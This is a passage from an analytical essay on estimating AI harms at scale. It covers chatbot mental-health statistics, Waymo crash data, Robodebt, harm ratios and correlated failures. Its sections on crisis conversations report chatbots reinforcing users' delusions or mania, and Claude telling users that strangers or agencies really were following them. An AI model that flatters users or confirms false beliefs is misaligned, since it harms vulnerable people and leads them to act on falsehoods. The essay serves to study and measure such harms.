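OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* used that figure to calculate totals of 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

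Both totals are prevalence figures that count people in difficulty. ChatGPT may have responded well to nearly all of them or badly to many. Estimating the number of errors requires multiplying the number of these conversations by the rate of poor responses in them.

The totals are rough even as counts of people. Gizmodo added a third group, the 0.15% of users who may be emotionally reliant on ChatGPT, and got nearly three million people. But OpenAI noted that the same person can belong to more than one group, so the sum includes some people more than once.

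OpenAI also warned that a system looking for something very rare will flag many people who don't have it. Suppose 400,000 of the 800 million users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detected 90% of them, or 360,000. If it also wrongly flagged one in 4,000 of everyone else, it would add about 200,000 people and report a total of 560,000. More than a third of that total would be false alarms.

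OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly users. With that many users, the same shares would amount to at least 700,000 and 1.5 million people. But the old shares may no longer hold, since OpenAI said in 2025 that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

### How often ChatGPT responds badly

OpenAI tested its model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and on another set of more than 1,000 about suicide and self-harm. Automatic graders judged that 92% of responses in the first test and 91% in the second complied with the behaviour OpenAI wanted. The previous version had scored 27% and 77%.

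OpenAI cautioned against multiplying the 9% failure rate on suicide and self-harm by 1.2 million people, which would give 108,000 people a week who get a poor response. It had chosen the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it said that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

The units don't match either. The 9% is a rate for test conversations, while the 1.2 million is a number of people, each of whom may send many messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which Gizmodo converted into 9 million messages a week. Multiplying those by 9% gives 810,000 poor responses instead of 108,000. (The definition for messages is broader, since it includes implicit signs as well as explicit ones.)

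OpenAI did study real traffic, but it published only how much the rate of poor responses had fallen, which was about 65% for both kinds of conversation. If the model had responded poorly to 10% of the 9 million messages before the update, it would now do so 315,000 times a week. If the earlier rate was 1%, the figure would be 31,500. Readers of the announcement could not tell which was closer.

The test results can't supply the missing information because they don't consistently match results in real traffic. In the mental health test, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%, while the failure rate in real traffic fell by 65%. In the suicide test, it fell from 23% to 9%, a relative drop of 61%, which is close to the drop in failures in real traffic.

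What counts as a poor response is also uncertain. OpenAI counted any response that did not fully comply with its guidelines as poor, so the failures may range from a clumsy phrase to active encouragement. Expert clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. They therefore disagreed 23% to 29% of the time, which is much higher than an error rate of 8% or 9%.

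### Newer tests of crisis conversations

Much better evidence from outside OpenAI became available in August 2026. Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model. Some older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, did so in 69% to 82%. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

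A company could therefore truthfully report a near-zero rate of encouraging suicide even if its model reinforced delusions in a third of the test conversations. Less dramatic failures may be even more common. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported on research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but often poor at referring people to resources.

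Neither Transluce's rates nor OpenAI's own are suitable for multiplying by OpenAI's user counts. Transluce used anonymised data about real conversations to make its 157 simulated users more realistic, but many of them represented difficult edge cases. The test is better suited to comparing models, because it used the same simulated users for each one.

### Measuring harmful conversations directly

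A company that can examine its own traffic can count the bad conversations instead of combining a prevalence figure with a test score. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?*, using about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower the user, meaning that the user could end up with false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. A small AI model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. The researchers worked from summaries of groups of conversations to protect users' privacy.

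The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users that strangers or government agencies really were following them, and treated technical glitches as proof. The researchers also found signs that harm had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. There were signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actions that went against the user's values in 0.018%.

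These rates come from real use rather than an artificially hard test, but they still depend on an AI model's judgement. More than 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's, but on a four-step scale it could still have rated some moderate cases as severe. Moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, so a few such mistakes could inflate the severe rate considerably. Other errors push the figures down. The first filter missed about a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating, and people who regret following Claude's advice don't always come back to say so.

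Sharma and colleagues applied the rates to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. About 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, and 48,000 would actually distort it.

The figure of 100 million is an assumption, which the researchers justified with ChatGPT's user numbers, while the rates come from Claude. People may have quite different conversations with the two chatbots. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot used mostly for personal advice could have a much higher rate, even if it responded exactly as Claude does.

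User feedback would be a poor substitute for this kind of measurement, because users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. An operator who counted complaints would miss many of the cases and might reward the behaviour.

The study has no human baseline either. Friends and relatives also tell people what they want to hear, and some internet forums mostly do that. A rate of one in 1,300 could be higher or lower than the rate the same users would have encountered elsewhere.

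### A checklist for published totals

Before relying on a total, check it for five faults:

| Fault | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denominator | Does the error rate apply to every action in the count? | Applying the error rate of Overviews to searches that don't show one |
| Unrepresentative test | Who chose the test cases, and did they choose hard ones? | Applying a 9% failure rate from difficult conversations to everyone in crisis |
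| Prevalence taken for error | Does the figure count difficult situations or bad responses to them? | Reading 1.2 million people at risk as 1.2 million failures |
| Severity ignored | What is the most trivial mistake that counts as an error? | Giving a museum's opening year the same weight as medical advice |
| No human baseline | How often would people have gone wrong without the AI system? | Counting wrong Overviews without checking the ordinary search results |

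## Whether AI actions replace human ones or add to them

If an AI system takes over work that people were already doing, its errors replace theirs. A hospital that moves a million routine decisions from its staff to a model with the same error rate will have as many wrong decisions as before, and fewer if the model's rate is lower. The size of the fleet makes no difference, because each action by the model replaces one by a person. On this view, it was unfair to compare one professional with a system that does the work of about 330,000.

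If the system is better than the people it replaces, not using it also does harm. A neurosurgeon quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers* compares driverless cars to a treatment that works so well in a trial that continuing to give anyone a placebo would be unethical. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of US state highway safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

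This objection is correct when AI actions replace human ones. But if an AI does something that no human would otherwise have done, its errors add to the total because there are no human errors for them to replace.

### A ratio for comparing the totals

The comparison can be written as a ratio:

harm ratio = (AI exposure × AI error rate) / (human exposure displaced × human error rate)

The *human exposure displaced* is the number of actions that people would have taken but now don't. The ratio divides the number of errors we expect from the AI system by the number we would have expected from people in the work they have given up. The deployment reduces the total number of errors if the ratio is below 1 and increases it if the ratio is above 1. Both error rates must use the same unit and count errors of the same severity.

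| Case | AI actions | Human actions displaced | Ratio at equal error rates | Ratio if the AI's rate is half the human rate | AI rate that keeps the total level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 1 million | 1 million | 1 | 0.5 | Same as the human rate |
| Half replacement | 1 million | 500,000 | 2 | 1 | Half the human rate |
| Tenfold growth | 10 million | 1 million | 10 | 5 | A tenth of the human rate |

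At the usual error rate of 1 in 10,000, for both people and AI, replacing a million human actions with a million AI actions leaves the total at 100 errors. If only half of the million AI actions replace human ones, the total rises from 50 to 100. If ten million AI actions replace a million human ones, it rises from 100 to 1,000.

"Half replacement" here means that half of the AI's actions replace human ones and the other half are new. If a company hands half of its staff's work to an AI system and adds no new work, that is full replacement, because every AI action replaces a human one.

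The ratio doesn't show how large the change is, since doubling a total of two errors adds only two. It also doesn't show whether any good the new actions do outweighs the added errors.

### Waymo's record

Car trips driven by AI almost entirely replace trips driven by people. Waymo describes its service as comparable to ride-hailing with human drivers, so most of its passengers would presumably have been driven by someone else or driven themselves.

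By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Crashes | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
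|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Three crashes is a small number, so chance could have raised or lowered it. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, it is about 79% to 85%.

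The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell from 93 to 7, and those with cyclists from 65 to 9. But rear-end crashes fell only by about half, from 169 to 88.

Waymo did this analysis itself, using a method its researchers published in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The human benchmark comes from police records and covers passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human count of injury crashes to account for the 32% that people never report to the police. It doesn't adjust the count of serious crashes in this way, so human drivers probably look slightly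 safer than they are.

The choice of unit also matters. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Official statistics often count crashes, while a robotaxi company counts its own vehicles that crash. Comparing the two would make a robotaxi with an average record look about twice as dangerous as a human driver. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both humans and robotaxis.

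### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Driverless car companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a scrape on the way into a car park, while human drivers usually call the police only about something worse. So the researchers read the description of each incident and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported. That left 159 of the 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies, and 64 of the 159 involved Waymo cars without a driver.

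Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring because the two analyses handled unreported crashes differently, though both relied on Waymo's published mileage.

The study also helps to explain the rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often, and the confidence interval includes no difference. A robotaxi can avoid hitting the car in front by driving carefully, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

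Some of the benefit comes from the fact that nobody was in the Waymo vehicle in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. Empty cars can't explain the drop in airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside.

*Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, a sceptical article, warns that even if robotaxis are safer on each trip, the number of Americans who die on the roads may not fall. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* responds to broader doubts about safety with evidence that points to an 80% to 90% lower risk of serious crashes. It is right about injuries in these cities, but the warning about total deaths still stands, because they also depend on how much driving there will be.

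### What the miles can show about deaths

In the IIHS data, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had 1.1 fatal crashes on average in 50 million miles, and a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's cars had none in their first 50 million miles.

With 271 million miles, the comparison is more informative but still inconclusive. Human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, but includes them in its count of three crashes with serious injury or worse. (That count excludes any crash for which it couldn't get the police report.) If all three were fatal, the difference from six could easily be luck, since a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the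 time. Luck would be a poor explanation if none were fatal.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, because the two have mostly the same causes, but it does not prove one, because a rare fault could cause deaths without causing many lesser injuries. Past mileage also could not reveal a fault introduced later, such as the example in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) of a defective software update that causes a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it.

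### The argument for not waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, asked how many people would die if regulators kept driverless cars off the road until they were nearly perfect. They modelled future road deaths in 500 scenarios, varying how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve, how quickly people adopt them and how much more people drive as a result. In every scenario, introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run.

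RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two cases:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer than drivers | By 2035 | From the start |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
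| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. The initial advantage of 10% accounts for little of this difference, because few people own the cars in the first years. Most of it comes from the assumption that the cars learn from being on the road. In the early case, they are nearly perfect by 2035, five years before the late case begins, and many people already own one.

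So the result depends on whether the cars need mass adoption to become safe. Waymo's history suggests that they don't. Its 271 million miles over several years are less than 0.01% of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a single year. With that small a fleet, along with test drivers and simulation, Waymo produced a car that has about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A regulator could have insisted on that level of safety without waiting for millions of people to buy worse cars first. But Waymo chose a few cities with little snow, and a car that anyone can use anywhere may need much more practice.

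Kalra and Groves did not recommend releasing the cars as soon as they were slightly better than average. Kalra pointed out that a backlash against a crash could halt the whole industry, and suggested a threshold somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect. (RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a company that develops autonomous vehicles, and says that he had no influence on the work.)

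### Koopman's replies

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, agrees that nobody should wait for perfection, but he does not think a lower total number of deaths is enough.

In *The case for AVs being 10 to 100 times safer* (2023), he argues that cars deployed at scale should be at least ten times safer than people, partly to leave room for uncertainty about how safe either is. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in its Phoenix area and 6.71 in San Francisco, which shows how large that uncertainty can be. Choosing slightly different streets for the comparison could easily erase a measured advantage of 10%, but not one of 80%.

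Koopman and Widen raise a related problem that they call a risk subsidy. A new robotaxi has automatic emergency braking, while many of the cars in the human benchmark are old and don't. The computer could therefore drive worse than a person would in the same vehicle and still beat the average. This is a good objection to a claimed improvement of 10%, but it doesn't explain Waymo's results. In an insurance study that Waymo carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent models and 92% fewer than all cars.

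Another reason is that a total doesn't reflect who the victims are. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that all cars become autonomous and American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. The harm ratio would be 0.25, and hardly anyone would accept the result. He therefore treats "no worse than human drivers" as one of several requirements, including that no identifiable group of road users should face a substantially higher risk than before.

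So far there is little sign that Waymo's cars shift risk in this way. The IIHS study found that they crashed with cyclists at a rate 19% above the human rate, but that estimate is based on only three crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times as high. In Waymo's much larger sample, the rate of injury crashes with cyclists was 86% below the human rate.

Koopman also argues that people will travel more as travel gets cheaper, so regulators should look at harm per person as well as per mile. If deaths per mile fell by 20% and people travelled 30% further, deaths per person would rise by 4%. Waymo answers that it prevents more than 80% of the crashes, so overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cause a net increase, which it considers unrealistic.

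Waymo's threshold is wrong, and in most cases it makes the company's position look weaker than it is. Waymo's cars have injury crashes at 18% of the human rate, so they could drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they displace before injury crashes increased. At the IIHS rate for all reportable crashes, the figure is about 3.1 miles. If robotaxis replaced all human driving, total mileage would have to rise more than fivefold before injury crashes increased. If they displaced only 1% of it, a 4.6% rise would be enough, provided robotaxis did all the extra driving.

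These limits are generous, but they depend on each trip replacing some human driving. When a passenger switches from a bus to a robotaxi, the bus still runs, so the robotaxi replaces no driving and every crash it has is an additional one. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population.

### The British standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain should be safer overall with these vehicles than without them.

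The phrase about drivers resembles the test for careless driving in British criminal law, which is whether someone's driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. That standard describes how people ought to drive, so it leaves out the drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers who count towards the average.

The difference can be large. Suppose, using made-up shares, that such drivers cover 5% of all miles and cause 40% of injury crashes. The other, careful drivers would then have 60% of the crashes over 95% of the miles, so their crash rate would be 63% of the average. A car that was 10% safer than average, like the one in RAND's early case, would have about 42% more crashes than a careful driver and would fail the British test. A car with Waymo's 82% reduction would still have about 72% fewer crashes than a careful driver.

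A fleet could match careful drivers mile for mile and still make the roads more dangerous if most of its journeys were new. Matching careful drivers is an aim about the AI's error rate, while making the roads safer overall is an aim about the harm ratio, which also takes the added journeys into account.

The government is implementing the Act gradually. It invited evidence on the safety principles in summer 2025, then on the rest of the rules from December 2025 to March 2026. It also moved the start of small commercial pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services forward to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme. It plans to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. How an assessor will measure a "careful and competent" driver remains a difficult question, because police record crashes but nobody records how many miles careful people drive.

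### Robodebt and added volume

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when automation removes a limit on how often an organisation acts. The scheme used simple arithmetic instead of AI, but AI has the same effect on volume.

Centrelink, the country's welfare agency, paid benefits according to what a person earned in each fortnight. It compared the earnings people had declared with their annual income in tax records. Before the scheme, officers investigated mismatches by finding out what the person had earned and when, contacting employers if necessary. This took time, so they could investigate only a small share of the cases.

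From 2016, a computer system sent letters asking people to confirm or correct their income online. If they didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the system divided their annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average. Officers no longer checked the cases. The number of letters rose from roughly 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income is uneven. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half of the year, then stops work and correctly claims benefits for the other half. The student's annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat the student as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and would demand repayment of money the student did not owe.

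The method was also unlawful. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated from averaged income had no proper legal basis. The following year it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million. The Royal Commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

Robodebt was much less accurate than the officers it replaced, so it can't show what happens when a system as accurate as a person acts more often. But we can work out how many mistakes its volume would have led to even if it had matched their accuracy. Suppose the officers made a serious mistake in one case in 100. With 20,000 cases a year, they would make 200 such mistakes. A system with the same error rate that sent 20,000 letters a week would make 10,400 a year. The harm ratio would be 52, and the system would have to make no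 more than one mistake in 5,200 letters to bring it down to 1.

The agency had not hired 52 times as many officers before 2016, and it would not have done so without the computer. A human officer's error rate would therefore have been the wrong standard for the scheme, even if someone had corrected the averaging.

### Telling replacement from addition

After an AI system has been running for a while, its operator can use records to estimate how many human decisions it has replaced. Suppose an insurer's staff used to decide 20,000 claims a month. A year after the insurer introduces an AI system, the staff decide 5,000 a month and the system decides 60,000. The system has replaced 15,000 human decisions and makes four times that many, so its error rate must be a quarter of the human rate to keep the total number of errors the same. If the staff's workload would have grown to 24,000 without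 the system, it has replaced 19,000 decisions, and its error rate must be just under a third of the human rate.

Before deployment, the cost of each action is the best clue to whether AI actions will replace human ones or add to them. People do more of something when it gets cheaper, and economists call the strength of this response the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1, a tenfold fall in cost brings a tenfold rise in use, and with an elasticity of 0.5, use rises about threefold. A robotaxi ride still requires a car, energy and space on the road, so its cost can't fall very far, whereas the cost of a letter, a phone call or a written decision can fall almost to zero.

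Automation is more likely to increase the number of actions when there is a backlog. Centrelink already had more mismatches than its officers could get through, and unread job applications, unaudited expenses and unanswered sales leads are similar backlogs. When the handling of such a queue is automated, the number of actions is likely to jump as soon as the system is switched on.

Some AI systems do work that people weren't doing before. Few offices paid anyone to take minutes at every meeting, so when an AI system does, the human exposure displaced is close to zero and the ratio stops being useful. The operator should instead compare having the minutes, mistakes included, with having none. The comparison is harder for a chatbot that gives advice late at night, because some users would otherwise have asked a friend, some would have searched the web, and some would have gone without advice.

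Whether the human work stops also matters. A company may announce that an AI system will replace a team's decisions, then keep the team deciding the same cases and use the system for new ones. Detecting this requires data on staff hours and the number of decisions people still sign, not just the number of AI decisions. If the staff move from making decisions to checking the system's, the system has replaced their decisions but gained a safeguard, and the operator should measure its error rate after the check.

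As a deployment grows, it can also change from replacing human actions to adding to them. The insurer's staff originally made only 20,000 decisions a month. Once the AI system has taken over all of them, any further decisions it makes that people would not have handled add errors without removing any human ones.

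## When a larger number of errors is worse, and when it is only larger

An AI system that adds new actions to those people already take will usually add errors, but it will also add the benefits of the new actions. Suppose an action brings a benefit *b*, goes wrong with probability *p*, and does harm *c* when it goes wrong. It is worth taking if *b* is greater than *pc*. The expected net gain from *N* such actions is *N*(*b* − *pc*), so if one is worth taking, the gain grows in proportion to the number taken. On this view, a large number of errors may mean only that the system has done a lot of work.

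### A favourable action, repeated

Suppose an AI system decides insurance claims. Each decision saves $5 of work and waiting, and one decision in 10,000 is a serious error that costs $20,000. The expected harm is $2 per decision, which leaves a net gain of $3.

| Decisions a day | Serious errors | Benefit | Harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 million | 100 | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million |
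| 10 million | 1,000 | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million |

A regulator who, alarmed by 1,000 errors a day, cut the system back to 10,000 decisions would prevent about $20 million of harm a day but give up about $50 million of benefit.

Repetition can also make a gamble safer. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma imagines a rescue centre with one team and two accidents. The team can go to one accident and certainly save one person, or go to the other and have a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise save nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. But suppose a designer has to choose one policy for 100 independent rescues. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes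 that if we take the point of view of whoever controls a whole fleet, we should choose the policy with the best expected total, even where one person making one choice could reasonably be more cautious.

This is a good argument, and it means that we can't judge a system by its error count without also considering the benefits. But it assumes that the numbers in the formula stay the same as *N* grows. The benefit per decision often falls, because people automate the most useful work first. If the last million of the 10 million decisions saved only $1 each, they would do $2 million of harm for $1 million of benefit, although the system as a whole would still produce a large gain. The harm per error can change too, and the rescues may not be independent. If the centre's software misjudged every accident in the same way, the risky policy would still save 150 people on average, but half the time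 it would save nobody.

### Losses that end the activity

Gains can make up for a loss only if the activity can continue afterward. A bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise returns 20% more than the stake on average. A trader who bets everything 20 times in a row will finish with an average of about 38 times the original money. That average comes entirely from a chance of about 1 in 27,000 of winning every bet and multiplying the money about a million times. In every other case, the trader ends up with nothing.

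In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, which was more than years of small profits on individual trades could cover. It needed a rescue within days and merged with a rival the following year.

An error that bankrupts no one can also end an activity, if it leads the public or a regulator to intervene. Suppose the claims system had to close for a year after a scandal. At $30 million a day, the lost benefit would be about $11 billion, far more than the direct harm to the victims. An operator choosing between a fast version of the system and a slower, safer one should count that loss.

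### More errors than anyone can put right

Most estimates of the harm from an error assume that someone will notice and correct it. Suppose the $20,000 figure for the claims system holds only if an appeals office fixes the mistake promptly, and an uncorrected mistake costs $100,000 because the claimant loses a home or a business. The office can handle 100 cases a day.

At a million decisions a day, the office corrects all 100 errors and the system gains $3 million. At 10 million decisions, the office corrects 100 errors and leaves 900. The harm is then $92 million a day against a benefit of $50 million, so the system loses $42 million. The error rate is the same at both volumes, and a pilot at the lower volume would not have revealed the loss.

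One solution is to expand the appeals office. If each extra correction cost $2,000 in staff time, 900 more corrections would cost $1.8 million a day, and the system would again be well worth running. So the problem is serious mainly where capacity grows slowly, as with judges and intensive care beds, or where the operator collects the benefit and somebody else has to pay for the corrections.

Overloaded correction systems can also create new errors. *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026) gives the example of copyright complaints to online platforms. Answering each complaint individually becomes so expensive that platforms have a strong incentive to build automated systems such as Content ID, which are faster but block some legitimate uses.

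People who are harmed may also go uncompensated. Under the economic loss doctrine, American courts generally refuse claims for financial losses that don't follow from an injury or damage to property. For example, someone who carelessly blocks a bridge usually doesn't have to repay the shops that lose customers. The usual justification is that liability would otherwise become unmanageable. As McKenna and Hartzog point out, the legal system therefore tends to deny liability altogether when the harm is widespread enough.

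But having one cause for many injuries can make compensation easier. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that when one algorithm replaces many human decision-makers, it creates common points of failure, which help victims to sue as a group. Personalised systems make group lawsuits harder, because they may have treated each victim differently.

### Who gains and who is harmed

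If the insurer keeps the $5 from each claims decision and the claimants bear the errors, the insurer gains $50 million a day and the claimants lose $20 million. The net gain gives the claimants no reason to accept the system. That would change if the insurer compensated every victim in full, which would still leave it $30 million a day.

Sometimes the people at risk do share the benefit. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, imagines a hospital where an AI tool cuts misdiagnoses in cancer screening from 10% to 5%. Because machines and people make different errors, the patients misdiagnosed with the tool would be almost entirely different from those whom doctors would have misdiagnosed. If the two kinds of error were independent, then out of 1,000 patients, 95 would avoid a misdiagnosis and 45 others would receive one that doctors would not have made. Those 45 would have a real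 grievance if nobody compensated them. But if nobody could tell before the screening who they would be, the tool halved every patient's risk, and all of them had a reason to want it.

That defence fails when the same people lose repeatedly. Suppose 10,000 people each apply to 20 employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 10% of applicants. That makes 20,000 wrong rejections. If the employers' mistakes are independent, each applicant gets two on average and practically nobody gets 20. If all the employers use one model that gives each applicant the same result every time, 1,000 people get 20 each and the other 9,000 get none.

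Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that applying to more places in a monoculture protects people far less than they would expect, so it studies the probability that all the models fail together as well as each model's own error rate. Comparing error rates would not reveal the difference, because every employer in the example is wrong 10% of the time in both cases.

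### The same error in every copy

Shared errors also change how the total varies from day to day. For example, two systems might each take 10 million actions a day. One makes independent errors at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The other usually makes none, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of a failure that causes a million errors.

| | Independent errors | Rare shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors a day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
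| Standard deviation | 32 | 31,600 |
| A typical day | 940 to 1,060 errors | No errors |
| Chance of a million-error day within a year | Practically zero | 31% |

The standard deviation measures how far the daily total usually strays from its average. For *N* actions with error rate *p*, its square is:

variance = *N* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between errors in any two actions, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Because ρ is multiplied by nearly the total number of actions, even a tiny correlation has a large effect. With 10 million actions, a correlation of 1 in 10,000 raises the standard deviation of the number of errors from 32 to about 1,000, which is as large as the average. Nobody would notice a correlation this weak by comparing two copies.

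The wider spread matters when the harm per error rises with the number of errors. An appeals office that could correct 1,100 errors a day would keep up with the independent errors, but it would need two and a half years to clear the queue after a single day with a million errors. If every error cost $20,000 no matter how many occurred, both systems would do the same average harm, and an operator with enough money could treat them alike.

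Clustering also has some advantages. A million errors in a day are hard to overlook, and if they share a cause, the operator may be able to stop them after the first few thousand. A steady 1,000 errors a day with 1,000 different causes could continue for years.

Copies of one AI model share its weaknesses, so they can fail together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes using the same base model for every agent in a system as the status quo. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises earlier theoretical work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan as showing that errors become perfectly correlated when institutions use the same model. That claim is too strong for most deployments, because the copies are usually working on different cases. A large share of them would fail on the same day only if something reached them all, such as a faulty update,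 a misleading news story or an attack that works on every copy.

Buying models from several companies may do less to prevent shared errors than it seems. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. In its simulated financial markets, AI agents failed together when the information was adversarial, making tracking errors five to seven times as large as those produced by noise alone. Trading algorithms far simpler than today's models have already failed together in a real market. In the Flash Crash of 2010, programs with similar rules briefly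 wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value.

### More of the same harm, or a new kind

McKenna and Hartzog argue that lawmakers and judges usually treat scale as a matter of quantity, and so overlook some of its effects. They use "scale is more" for cases where the same kind of harm grows as the activity increases, though not always in exact proportion. They use "scale is different" for cases where a new kind of harm appears once there is enough of the activity.

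A facial recognition camera that misidentifies someone may get them wrongly arrested, and more cameras will cause more wrongful arrests. But when the cameras are everywhere, people also lose the ability to go out in public without being tracked. That loss doesn't depend on the cameras making mistakes, and it could get worse as they become more accurate.

They describe four ways in which scale can be different:

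- It can affect other people. A company that collects enough data about its users can draw conclusions about people who never gave it any.
- It can create new problems. Here they rely on Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that one employer's arbitrary hiring rule is usually not a serious moral concern, because other employers are arbitrary in different ways. If they all adopt the same algorithm, it can exclude a person from a whole field of work.
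- It can undermine the original judgement about costs and benefits. One website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription is an annoyance, but thousands of them can make people distrust everything they see online.
- It can change which remedies work. Suing over each false statement is futile when machines produce them automatically, and a class action adds up the losses of its members without having to consider anyone else.

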